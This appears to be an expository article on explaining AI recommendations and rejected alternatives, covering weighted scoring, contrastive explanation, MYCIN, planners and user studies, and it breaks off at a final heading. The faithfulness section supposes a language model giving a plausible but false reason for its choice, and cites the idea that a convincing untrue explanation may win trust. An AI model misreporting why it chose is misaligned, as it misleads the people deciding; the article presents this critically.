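# Explaining an AI recommendation and the alternatives it rejected to the person who decides

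## What a person needs to know about a recommendation

Computer systems increasingly help people choose between options. Purchasing software ranks suppliers, and chatbots suggest which treatments to ask a doctor about. The system recommends one option, and a person accepts it or takes another. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, considers what the system should show that person besides its choice. Engineers were already building explanations into expert systems, which are programs that reason from hand-written rules, in the 1970s.

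Explaining a recommendation takes more than explaining a prediction. A system that predicts whether a supplier will deliver late produces one estimate, which can later be checked against what happened, and an explanation can stop at the inputs that raised or lowered it. A system that recommends a supplier may need such estimates too, but it also needs an option set (all the options it compared, including those it ruled out before scoring), criteria for comparing them, and weights that set how much each criterion counts. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes the typical problem of decision theory in much these terms, and adds that the theory's models generally give little help with explaining the outcome to the user. Later events can't prove that price deserved half the total weight, because that number records what the buyer cares about, or what somebody at the software company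 assumed she cares about.

### Three suppliers

Suppose a purchasing system gives each of three suppliers a score out of 10 on each criterion, with higher price scores for cheaper offers. It multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results for each supplier.

| Supplier | Price (weight 0.5) | Delivery (0.3) | Reliability (0.2) | Total | Required certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
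| A | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7.3 | yes |
| B | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7.2 | yes |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | no |

To disagree intelligently with a recommendation, a buyer needs to know which options the system considered, which constraints excluded some of them, the criteria and their weights, the recommended option's margin over the others, how uncertain the result is, and what would change it. If the system recommends option A and the only explanation given is that A delivers quickly and makes few mistakes, the explanation is true but leaves her almost no way to question the choice.

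C has the highest total of the three, but the system rejected it because the rules require a certificate that C does not hold, and no score could have changed that. B holds the certificate and lost to A by 0.1 points. A buyer who hears only that the system rejected both will treat them alike. It would be more sensible to ask whether the certificate rule really applies to C, or when C expects its certificate, and to examine the scores closely for B. The buyer should also know which suppliers are missing from the table, because a supplier that the system never found was never compared with A.

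The criteria and weights explain why B was rejected. Erwig and Kumar (2022), in *Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, take the weighted differences between two options, criterion by criterion. They add up the differences that count against the winner, which they call the barrier, and look for the smallest set of favourable differences that outweighs it. In their example, a BMW beats a Honda by 0.95 to 0.89 although it costs more and burns more fuel. Those two drawbacks add up to 0.04 and the BMW's advantage in safety is worth 0.07, so safety is enough to explain the choice without mentioning comfort. A loses 1.5 points to B on price (0.5 × 3), gains 1.2 on delivery (0.3 × 4) and gains 0.4 on reliability (0.2 × 2). An explanation that put A's win down to fast delivery alone would be wrong, because A needs both advantages to make up for price, and even then it wins by only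 0.1. The same calculation puts C ahead of A by 0.7, so the explanation has to mention the certificate separately.

A margin of 0.1 means little unless the buyer knows how accurate the scores are. If A's delivery score should be 8 rather than 9, A's total drops to 7.0 and B wins. If the scores are accurate only to within a point, A and B are effectively tied, and a forecast of a supplier's punctuality seems likely to be less accurate than that.

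Then there are the weights. Let *w* be the weight on price, and let delivery and reliability share the rest in their present ratio of 3 to 2. Leaving price aside, A then averages 8.6 on the other two criteria and B averages 5.4, so the totals are:

A = 6*w* + 8.6(1 − *w*)

B = 9*w* + 5.4(1 − *w*)

B overtakes A when 3*w* exceeds 3.2(1 − *w*), that is, when *w* passes 3.2/6.2, or about 0.52. A buyer who set the weight at 0.5 presumably had no firm view against 0.52, so a small change in the weight could reverse the order of A and B. C's total is 8 whatever the weights, and with a certificate it would win at every price weight between roughly 0.23 and 0.72. Because the case for C depends almost entirely on that document, a buyer with an hour to work on this decision should probably use it on the certificate.

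### Why this one rather than that one

The explanation that A delivers quickly is one-sided because it gives reasons only for the recommended option. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) found that most explanations have this form, though some designs compare the best option with the second best or with a group of others. A contrastive explanation answers "why A rather than B?", and philosophers call B the foil. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the recommendation, such as setting the price weight to 0.55.

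Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse because both mention something that did not happen, and some researchers use the terms almost interchangeably. A contrastive explanation refers to an outcome that did not occur, called the foil (the system recommending B), while a counterfactual is a cause that did not occur (a heavier weight on price). One explanation can contain both. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) study recommender systems, which rank products or other items for a user based on her past choices. To explain why item T ranks above item C, they look for the smallest set of past choices whose removal from her profile would put C above T. The reversal must happen when the recommender runs again without those choices, so the user could in principle check the explanation, which is rarely possible.

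The argument that explanations should be contrastive owes most of its influence in AI to Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019). Miller, a computer scientist, thought his colleagues were designing explanations by their own intuition of what a good one looks like. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and drew out four findings. People ask why one event happened instead of another. They expect one or two selected causes, rarely the complete list. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They explain in conversation, fitting what they say to what they think the other person believes.

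Miller's standard example of the contrast is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed. It is useless to someone who wonders why she did not turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is also a reason to turn it on. The philosopher Peter Lipton, on whom Miller relies here, adds that the contrast makes explaining easier. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to point to the six legs. A full explanation of why it is a beetle would also include its eyes and wings, but they are not needed to answer this question.

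The finding about selection conflicts with the long list that the supplier example produced, since hardly anyone wants all of it at once. The foil makes it possible to select from that list. A buyer who asks about C needs only the certificate, while a buyer who asks about B needs the three differences and the margin. The rest has to be available for the next question. The finding about probabilities needs more care, because it concerns what people find satisfying as an answer to why something happened. A buyer may well be satisfied with an explanation of why A won that never mentions how uncertain the scores are, but she would still be worse off for not knowing.

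Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers whom Miller discusses, hold that some "why" questions simply ask how a fact came about, not why it happened rather than something else. People typically ask these questions out of curiosity, and the right answer traces the chain of causes. A survey by Ahn and colleagues (2025), reported in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, gives this view some support. Each of the 698 participants read one scenario, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis, and ranked six styles of explanation for it. Overall, the complete explanation, which gave all the causes, ranked above the contrastive ones on every measure, including trust and understandability. The order changed with the scenario, and for the refused loan people preferred to read what would have got them the loan, or how they differed from someone who got it. However, participants were judging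 decisions about a person and had nothing to choose themselves. The contrastive explanations compared that person with other people, or with the same person's past or hypothetical circumstances, never one available option with another. The survey is a good reason not to assume that people always prefer contrast, but it leaves open whether contrast helps somebody who has to pick a supplier.

### Working out which alternative the person means

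People who ask why something happened rarely state their foil, the alternative they have in mind. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton supposedly said that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, which is not what the questioner wanted to know. Besch and Gerstenberg's *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* (2026) uses this story to introduce an experiment on how listeners work out the unstated alternative.

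The researchers wrote 15 short scenes, five situations in three versions each. In one, Sally opens a window, and someone asks why. About 50 participants chose whether the questioner meant why Sally rather than Frank, why open it rather than leave it shut, or why the window rather than the air conditioning. Three other groups of about the same size judged the alternatives without seeing the question. One group picked what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another picked the alternative closest to what she did, and the last picked what could have happened instead. Across all 45 alternatives, the foil, the alternative people read into the question, correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. The three measures overlap a good deal, so their effects are hard to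 separate, but a second analysis, using the raw choices, also ranked the hindsight judgments first. Listeners seem to take in the outcome and then consider what would have been natural to do instead.

Four language models did the same task 50 times per scene. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the most common human reading in 12 of 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6, and Qwen2.5-7B in 5, which is what random guessing among three answers would give. Even the better models' choices of foil were only loosely related to their own judgments of what could have happened instead. These scores are weak evidence about what a current chatbot would do in conversation, because the models had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first, two of them are small, and the newest dates from 2025. The human results also have limits, since participants chose from three ready-made foils, and in speech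 the stress on a word would often show which foil was meant.

Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that users of chatbots may have to state the foil. A system that recommends from a list can make this easy by printing B and C beside A and letting the buyer click on the one she wonders about. Guessing the foil is still useful when the system has grounds for it, and Buçinca and colleagues tested explanations built around the user's likely choice in an experiment on exercise advice. But a list of rejected options will not include every foil. In a dialogue Miller invented, a person asks a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders why it did not label an eight-legged animal an octopus, and the honest answer is that the program only classifies arthropods. Similarly, a buyer may want to know why the system did not recommend staying with her present supplier when nobody entered that supplier as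 an option.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the choice

In the supplier example, the sum that ranks the options also explains the ranking. Most current systems can't be explained this way. A recommender or a language model learns from data and contains no short table of criteria and weights that a buyer could read. The user usually gets a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself, in a separate step, produces after the choice.

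An explanation of a recommendation can be judged on its plausibility and its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right. Suppose a language model picks supplier A because A is first in the list, but writes that A offers the best delivery and reliability. This is true of A, and the buyer is satisfied. She then gives price more weight, expecting the recommendation to change, but it stays the same. Shuffling the list would have revealed the real cause, and experimenters test language models in a similar way.

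Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached reasons for the program's own. They also warn against concluding that an explanation is faithful because people decide better with it. Their counterexample is a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results would improve, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They add that a designer's claim that a model is interpretable by construction also needs testing.

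An explanation of a complicated model is an approximation and loses something, so one proposal is to measure its faithfulness by degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses that proposal's definitions and adds the sensible condition that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

Miller makes a related distinction between explanation and justification. A justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. He also remarks that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes serve better than the true one if the aim is to win a person's trust. That may suit whoever wants the recommendation accepted, but it defeats the main reason the person deciding has for asking for an explanation.

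### Following the system and departing from it

A person can err by following a recommendation that is wrong, which is called overreliance, or by departing from one that is right, which is called underreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on the misuse and disuse of automation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that neither is the same as trust. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. A person may also do well by accepting everything a very accurate system recommends, without ever having told good advice from bad.

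Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person decides correctly alone, then switches after seeing wrong advice. If she was already wrong and the system agrees with her, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. Rates under the two definitions are not comparable, and low rates under the narrow one can leave out many failures. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, bad advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right, and teams missed 3.9% of the chances to take good advice (underreliance). But when one AI backed a team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%.

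Both terms presuppose a right answer, as in a quiz. A choice between A and B may not have one if it depends on whether price should get a weight of 0.50 or 0.52, so a buyer who overrides the system has made no error that an experimenter could score. With three options, a buyer can also reject a wrong recommendation and choose another wrong option, a mistake that neither term covers.

Explanations may not reduce both errors. Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments that tried various measures to improve reliance, and counted 7 with a positive effect, 5 with a negative one and 6 with no clear effect. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the features of an explanation that predicted whether the AI was correct differed from the features that people trusted, which may explain some of the failures.

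## MYCIN and automated planners: reasons read from explicit rules

In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on which bacteria were probably making a patient ill and which antibiotics to use. Its medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules that the group had collected from specialists. MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying those rules, so it could explain a conclusion by printing the ones it had used, much as the sum in the supplier example explains the ranking.

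MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe had added to display the current rule in the programming language LISP, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the 1984 book *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, edited by Bruce Buchanan and Shortliffe. The group then realised that the same rule, translated into English, would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor.

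### Moving up and down the chain of rules

A typical MYCIN rule concludes that an organism is probably *Neisseria* if it is round and its Gram stain, a laboratory dye test, is negative. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion when the conditions definitely hold. MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could identify one, and when it could not yet settle a rule's condition, it made that condition a new goal and looked up the rules for it. It asked the doctor for some facts. It recorded all this in a history tree, which listed each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal and why any of them had failed.

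*Methods for Generating Explanations*, another chapter of the book, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program replies that it is trying to classify the organism. It lists what it has already established (the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen). It also prints the rule it is working on, by which an infection caught outside hospital would point to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves one level up the tree and explains that it needs the family to identify the organism.

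The HOW command moves down the tree. When the doctor uses it to ask about the oxygen, the program cites Rule 27. When she asks about the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question. The chain of reasons ends at something she typed in, so she can catch the mistake if she typed it wrongly.

### Why the program rejected streptococcus

The same chapter has a doctor ask why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. This is harder to answer, because MYCIN had not applied any rule against streptococcus. It had only failed to apply a rule in its favour. The program therefore has to look for the ways in which it could have reached the conclusion:

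1. It recognises that the question concerns the identity of the organism and that the value in question is streptococcus.
2. It takes the stored list of rules that can conclude something about identity and keeps those that can conclude streptococcus. Only Rule 33 is left.
3. It looks up Rule 33 in the history tree and reports that the rule did not succeed for this organism.
4. The doctor asks for details. The program answers that the second condition of Rule 33, that the organism is round, was already known to be false, so it never tried the rule.

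She then asks why the organism can't be round, and the program replies that it is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape. This is a good answer for someone who has to decide, because she can check the shape under the microscope again.

However, it gives her only one obstacle. *Explanation*, a short note on systems of the same type, describes a procedure in which the system finds the rules for the rejected conclusion and reports the first condition whose certainty is below 0.2. A later condition may also be false, so Rule 33 might still fail even if the organism turned out to be round. The doctor has learned why the program rejected streptococcus but not what would make the program accept it. A condition with a certainty of 0.19 also fails in the same way as one that is plainly false, though a doctor would want to check the 0.19 condition much more carefully.

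Other candidates lost without failing any test. In the sample answers that Scott and colleagues print, *E. coli* has a certainty of 0.74 and *Bacteroides* 0.70. A doctor who asks whether the program considered *Bacteroides* learns that it did and which rule supported that candidate. *Bacteroides* lost narrowly, like supplier B, while Streptococcus failed a test, like supplier C, which lacked the certificate. MYCIN's answers let the doctor distinguish these two kinds of rejection, but she has to ask about each candidate.

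### Comparing the doctor's prescription with MYCIN's

Choosing drugs was harder to explain than identifying bacteria. Picking the best drug for each organism could mean giving four drugs for four organisms, and doctors rarely want to give more than two. In *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, Clancey admits that the logic of the original drug program was "too confusing to explain easily". The group started again with a design that would be easier to explain.

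The new program ranked the drugs for each organism as first, second or third choices. It then worked through a fixed list of combinations, from best to worst: one first-choice drug, two first-choice drugs, one first and one second, one first and one third, and so on. It checked whether each proposal covered all the likely organisms, whether two of its drugs belonged to the same class, and whether the patient had an allergy or another reason to avoid any of the drugs. It recommended the first proposal that passed.

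MYCIN could therefore reject a drug at a definite step and name that step. When a doctor asks why it did not suggest penicillin against a staphylococcus, the program answers that the organism is not definitely sensitive to penicillin and that better drugs are available. But when another doctor asks about ampicillin with gentamicin for *E. coli*, the program finds no step at which it rejected them. They were a plausible choice but were not in the best combination, so the program prompts the doctor to enter a complete prescription of her own.

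She chooses gentamicin throughout, with ampicillin added for *E. coli*. MYCIN checks her prescription for contraindications and compares it with its own choice of chloramphenicol and gentamicin. Both use two drugs, so their ranks determine which prescription is preferred. Hers counts as one first choice and one third choice, and MYCIN's as one first and one second, which comes earlier in the list. The printed comparison shows that the two prescriptions rank equally for *E. coli*, the staphylococcus and a less likely fourth organism, and differ only for *Klebsiella*, where hers is a third choice and MYCIN's is a first. If she has good reason to doubt that *Klebsiella* is involved, most of the case against her prescription no longer applies.

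The doctor could also exclude a drug and rerun MYCIN. Without chloramphenicol, the program recommends gentamicin and methicillin and labels the result "substantially inferior". The rerun shows what the doctor would have to give up to avoid a drug, which no single failed condition could show. Scott and colleagues report no test of whether MYCIN's answers helped doctors catch its mistakes, so the argument for these answers depends on the information they contain.

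### What a rule leaves out

MYCIN's explanations were faithful because the program had applied the rules it printed. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975 and helped build the explanations, came to think faithfulness was not enough. He tried to reuse MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students, and was surprised by how little the explanations could help a student.

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* uses the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline" as its main example. MYCIN could print that rule but not the justification for it, which is that tetracycline settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection that other drugs have failed to cure, instead of only being able to obey or ignore the rule.

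Clancey found that the specialists often couldn't justify their own rules either, or justified them slowly and tentatively, but he did not think they were hiding steps. The causal steps linking the drug to the teeth are the same for every child, so a doctor has no reason to go through them each time, and a rule that omits them works just as well until someone asks about an exception.

Printing a rule can also mislead, because some of its conditions are not reasons. One MYCIN rule requires that the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there only to keep the program from asking about children's drinking habits, but a reader would naturally take it as evidence about the infection. Certainty factors can mislead too. Clancey explains that in rules about causes they generally combine how likely a disease is with how important it is to consider treating it, so a doctor who reads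 0.74 for *E. coli* and 0.70 for *Bacteroides* as probabilities may be misreading both.

A faithful explanation of the order of MYCIN's questions would be useless to a doctor. If she asked why the program asks about alcoholism before steroids, the answer would be that it tries rules in numerical order, and the alcoholism rule is number 535 while the steroid rule is number 543.

Clancey responded by recording three more kinds of knowledge: why a rule holds (support), how diseases and symptoms are grouped (structure), and the plan for ordering questions (strategy). He wrote a small program that explained 40 rules about bacterial meningitis by fitting them to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, it explained that an alcoholic can breathe organisms from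 the mouth and throat into the lungs and has weaker defences against infection. This explanation is more useful than the rule alone, but the reader still has to know how the organisms get from the lungs to the brain's lining.

NEOMYCIN, a later system, reorganised MYCIN's knowledge and diagnostic strategy for teaching (Clancey and Letsinger, *NEOMYCIN*). It gave the strategy its own rules, which applied to any disease. One rule had the program ask general questions. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) noted that these rules still needed to be justified. For example, a general question makes sense when the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare. If the program has to check those conditions, it needs more information from the doctor and may fail to apply the strategy in cases where it would have helped.

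By then he had also stopped thinking of a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct. He now preferred to call it a design rationale, which should explain what went wrong when people used the previous version of the rule. He also faulted his earlier work for treating the program as an expert that passed knowledge down to its users, and pointed to work by Moore and Swartout on explanation as something that both sides build together. The idea of a design rationale suits the weights in the supplier example. Nobody can prove those weights correct, but somebody may still be able to tell the buyer who set the price weight at 0.5 and what went wrong when it was 0.4.

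### Putting the user's alternative into a planner

The explanation for ruling out streptococcus is short because one condition blocked it. Often an alternative is possible but costs more, as with the ampicillin. This is usually the case with a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading to a goal, using a model of what each action requires, changes and costs.

Suppose a planner has to send a van from a depot to a hospital. It gives each route one point for each minute, two for each pound of toll and six for driving past a school, and looks for the route with the lowest total.

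| Route | Minutes | Toll | Passes the school | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 25 | £4 | no | 33 |
| Market | 32 | none | yes | 38 |
| Market, then bridge | 32 | £4 | no | 40 |
| Ring road | 42 | none | no | 42 |

The planner recommends the bridge. The driver would have gone through the market and asks why the planner did not. To answer her, the software adds to the model the constraint that the route must go through the market, then solves the problem again. Two routes satisfy the constraint, and the planner returns the one with fewer points, 38. It then compares this route with the bridge route. Going through the market takes 7 minutes longer (7 points), saves £4 (8 points) and passes the school (6 points), so it is 7 − 8 + 6 = 5 points worse.

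The driver can now see what the recommendation depends on. If the school is closed for the holidays, the six points should not count, and the market route wins with the lower score, 32 to 33. It also wins if she thinks saving a pound is worth more than 3.25 minutes of driving, because the bridge route then scores more than 25 + 4 × 3.25 = 38. To find this out, she needed to know only the alternative she had in mind, not the whole map.

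By solving again, the planner compares its recommendation with the best version of her idea. That comparison is usually fair, but the best version may not be the one she meant. If she wanted to drop off a parcel at the market and then take the bridge, she has to add the bridge as a second constraint, and the result is a route that takes 7 minutes longer and saves nothing. If the hospital needs the delivery within 40 minutes, the planner finds no solution that uses the ring road. The deadline is then the explanation, and a cost comparison is irrelevant.

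Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, builds this kind of tool for systems that combine separate steps with continuous change, such as a moving car. A user can ask why the plan does not replace one action with another, leave an action out, or do something before or after a certain time. For each type of question, the tool builds a model in which any valid plan must follow the user's suggestion, then compares the resulting plan with the original.

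Sarwar also addresses a problem that does not arise in the van example. For hybrid systems in general, no method can always decide whether a plan exists. If the planner finds nothing, the user's alternative may be impossible, or the planner may have missed a plan that works. The user needs to know which before she drops her idea. Sarwar therefore proposes a separate check that tries to prove that no plan exists within a given bound.

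### A schedule for nurses

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a hospital scheduler that applies the same method to a problem with many side effects. The scheduler assigns nurses to shifts under twenty policies, most of which are individual nurses' preferences. It may break a policy, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. Breaking a nurse's preference adds 3 points. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, so assigning one nurse to a night shift that needs three adds 7.

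A manager can ask why the program gave Zelda 3 February off. The program forbids that day off, solves again and finds a penalty of 3, because Zelda prefers her days off to start on a Saturday. It then explains that the schedule would violate this preference without the day off. The manager can also ask why Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February. Howard has no preferences of his own, but when the program has to give him the shift, the new schedule moves another nurse, Yanni, to the night shift against her wishes. The manager could not have found this reason by looking only at Howard's schedule.

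Howard's case also shows how an explanation of this kind can overstate what the solver found. The solver could not finish searching for the best alternative schedule, so the software stopped it after five seconds without an improvement and used the latest schedule it had. Yet the manager reads that "all possible schedules" would violate policies, which an unfinished search can't establish. The software adds a note that other schedules might violate different policies, but a schedule that violates none might also exist. A more accurate explanation would be that the program found no schedule without a violation in the time available.

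Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine found each one clear at first reading, but five wanted more information about Howard and three about Zelda. With so few people, and no decision for them to make, the survey can show only that the sentences are readable. Clancey's criticism applies here too. The explanation gives the policy but omits that Yanni's preference for day shifts counts exactly as much as giving a nurse two consecutive days off to rest. Merhout and Inclezan chose those weights, and a manager might well have chosen others.

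### Shorter answers from belief-desire-intention agents

Solving a problem again can take a long time, but in some systems the explanation can come directly from the program's structure, as it did in MYCIN. One example is a belief-desire-intention agent, a program whose designers describe its behaviour in terms of beliefs about the world, goals and the plans it has adopted to reach them. Its options form a tree in which each goal branches into different ways of achieving it.

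Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses a robot that fetches coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. Suppose it picks up its own staff card and someone asks why. The full explanation has six parts:

- it has the goal of getting kitchen coffee
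- it has its own card
- a staff card is available
- Ann is not in her office
- it prefers its own card to a colleague's
- it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee

If the person asks why the system took its own card rather than a colleague's, only two parts of the explanation remain: the system has its own card, and it prefers to use it. The method finds the point in the tree where the two actions branch. It drops the goals and conditions above that point, because they apply equally to both actions, and keeps the conditions and preferences that explain the choice between the branches. If the person doesn't name an alternative (the "foil"), the method works out the answer for every valid foil and combines them, which makes the explanation longer again.

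Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant as the full one grew. This is a strong argument for asking the user which alternative she has in mind.

He then tested the explanations on people recruited online. After he removed careless and inconsistent responses, 104 of the 161 remained. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones and a third read none. Everyone judged six short scenarios, three about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation and said which they preferred.

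They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and there was no significant difference in the remaining two. Where they preferred the full one, it was perhaps because the contrastive explanation, though accurate, answered a question that few people would ask. In one of these scenarios, a robot turns a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is that it has a spatula. Winikoff points out that the foil was tossing the pancake in the air, which readers may never have considered. They probably wondered why the robot turned the pancake at that moment, and only the full explanation mentions that the first side was ready. In the other, a drone with a low battery flies to a charging station after agreeing to guide a rescuer. The contrastive explanation gives the reason it flew there instead of charging at once, but leaves out the low battery.

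The group given contrastive explanations also trusted the systems more than the group given full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the explanations.

Surprisingly, in the spatula and low-battery scenarios, people who read no explanation were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read the full explanation. These were also the two scenarios in which participants preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one, so people may ask for an explanation that makes them less sure of a sensible action. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. For instance, the drone's full explanation includes the fact that the drone has received no new requests, which is odd to read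 just after learning that it had accepted one. He also cites Kaptein and colleagues, who found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation.

His discussion slightly overstates his data in saying that full explanations reduced trust compared with none. Trust was lower, but not significantly, and the significant result was for confidence in those two scenarios. Several other findings are close to the usual significance threshold, and the study ran many tests. A more important limit for a person who has to decide is that the robot and the drone always acted sensibly, so more trust was the right response and less confidence was a step towards underreliance. If the drone had been about to abandon an injured person, an explanation that lowered confidence would have been better, but this study can't show which kind would have lowered it.

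### A model that can trace or re-solve the alternative

All these methods need someone to write the model in a readable form. MYCIN could find Rule 33 because it had a list of the rules that lead to streptococcus and a record of what had happened to each one. The van's planner could calculate the cost of the market route because roads, tolls and penalties were separate entries in its model. The driver still can't ask about a road that nobody has added to the map.

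A neural network that has learned to diagnose infections from past cases may be more accurate than MYCIN, but it has no rule for streptococcus that a doctor could read to see which condition failed. She can change the input and see whether the diagnosis changes, but she can't require the diagnosis to be streptococcus and have the network work out what else would have to be true. Similarly, a language model told to recommend supplier B will argue for B, but it can do so without recalculating anything.

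Many real systems combine the two kinds of model. A route planner may take its travel times from a neural network trained on traffic data. Given an estimate of 25 minutes for the bridge route, the planner can explain exactly why it recommends that route over the one through the market, but it has no rule to show the driver that explains the estimate.

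## Exercise advice that compares the AI's choice with the user's likely choice

The van planner could compare its route with the driver's because she had asked about the market. Many users never ask, so the system has no alternative to compare with its own choice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts which option a person would probably have chosen and explains its recommendation by comparing it with that option. They mainly wanted to know whether people who read these explanations would get better at making the decision without help.

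They give the example of a clinician who is considering medication B when the system recommends medication A. A list of A's merits may not change her mind, since she may already agree with all of it. She would learn from a comparison that B suits most patients because the treatment is short, but A is less likely to interact with the drugs this patient already takes.

The experiment used an easier task with a similar structure. Participants read a few lines about a fictional person and chose the best exercise for that person from a list of seven: aerobics, bicycling, boxing, a mix of jogging and walking, pilates, resistance training and swimming.

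### From two scores to an explanation

The system works in four steps, each with its own module:

1. A task model scores every exercise for the person and recommends the one with the highest score.
2. A human model, trained on the choices of untrained people, scores the same exercises. The exercise it ranks highest, other than the recommended one, becomes the foil.
3. A contrast module subtracts the foil's weighted scores from those of the recommended exercise, criterion by criterion.
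4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the differences into prose.

The two scoring models use the same formula with different weights. The formula subtracts points if an exercise is too hard or too easy for the person, and adds points if the exercise serves the person's goals and fits a preference for indoor or outdoor, group or solitary activity. To find the task model's weights, a kinesiologist (a specialist in human movement) on the research team sorted exercises for 12 fictional people into best, second-best and the rest, which produced 322 pairs of a better and a worse exercise. The researchers subtracted the scores within each pair, fitted a linear classifier to predict from the differences which exercise was better, and used the classifier's coefficients as the weights. When they left one fictional person out of the fitting, the weights put 86% of that person's pairs in the kinesiologist's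 order.

The human model's weights came from 100 choices by 20 people recruited online, and the model predicted 69% of pairs correctly. A much higher figure was unlikely because the participants often disagreed with each other.

One of the fictional people is Natalie, who is 62 and retired, does little exercise, and likes indoor and group activities. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The task model recommends pilates and the foil is resistance training. The numbers in this table are invented to show the subtraction:

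| Criterion | Expert's weight | Pilates | Resistance training | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable intensity | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +2.4 |
| Indoors and in a group | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Pilates gets 4.0 points in total and resistance training 2.6. The 1.4-point difference comes from flexibility, where pilates leads by 2.4, and muscle building, where it trails by 1.0. The other two criteria cancel out. The module therefore gives GPT-4 one criterion that favours pilates and one that favours resistance training. GPT-4 adds everyday knowledge that connects them to Natalie, such as that pilates lengthens the muscles. The finished explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

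This explanation is short, and it is mostly faithful because the differences come from the same calculation that picked pilates. The first author read all the explanations and found that GPT-4 sometimes mixed up indoor and outdoor preferences but made no other major errors. However, GPT-4 receives only the names of the criteria, not the size of the differences, so the reader can't tell whether pilates won by a wide or narrow margin.

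The subtraction also uses the expert's weights for both exercises. Suppose untrained people give muscle a weight of 4 and flexibility a weight of 1. Resistance training then scores 4.2 and pilates 3.0. With the scores in the table, pilates comes out ahead only if flexibility counts for more than 0.625 times as much as muscle, and Natalie never said which goal matters more to her. Someone who picks resistance training may already know that pilates is better for flexibility. The explanation helps a user who didn't know that, but it doesn't settle a disagreement about weights.

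In the experiment, the expert's weights also decided which answers were correct, so participants could learn partly by coming to weigh the goals as the expert did. Those weights don't seem arbitrary, since another person who claimed expertise in kinesiology scored 96% on the task in a pilot study, while ordinary participants averaged about 32%.

### What participants learned

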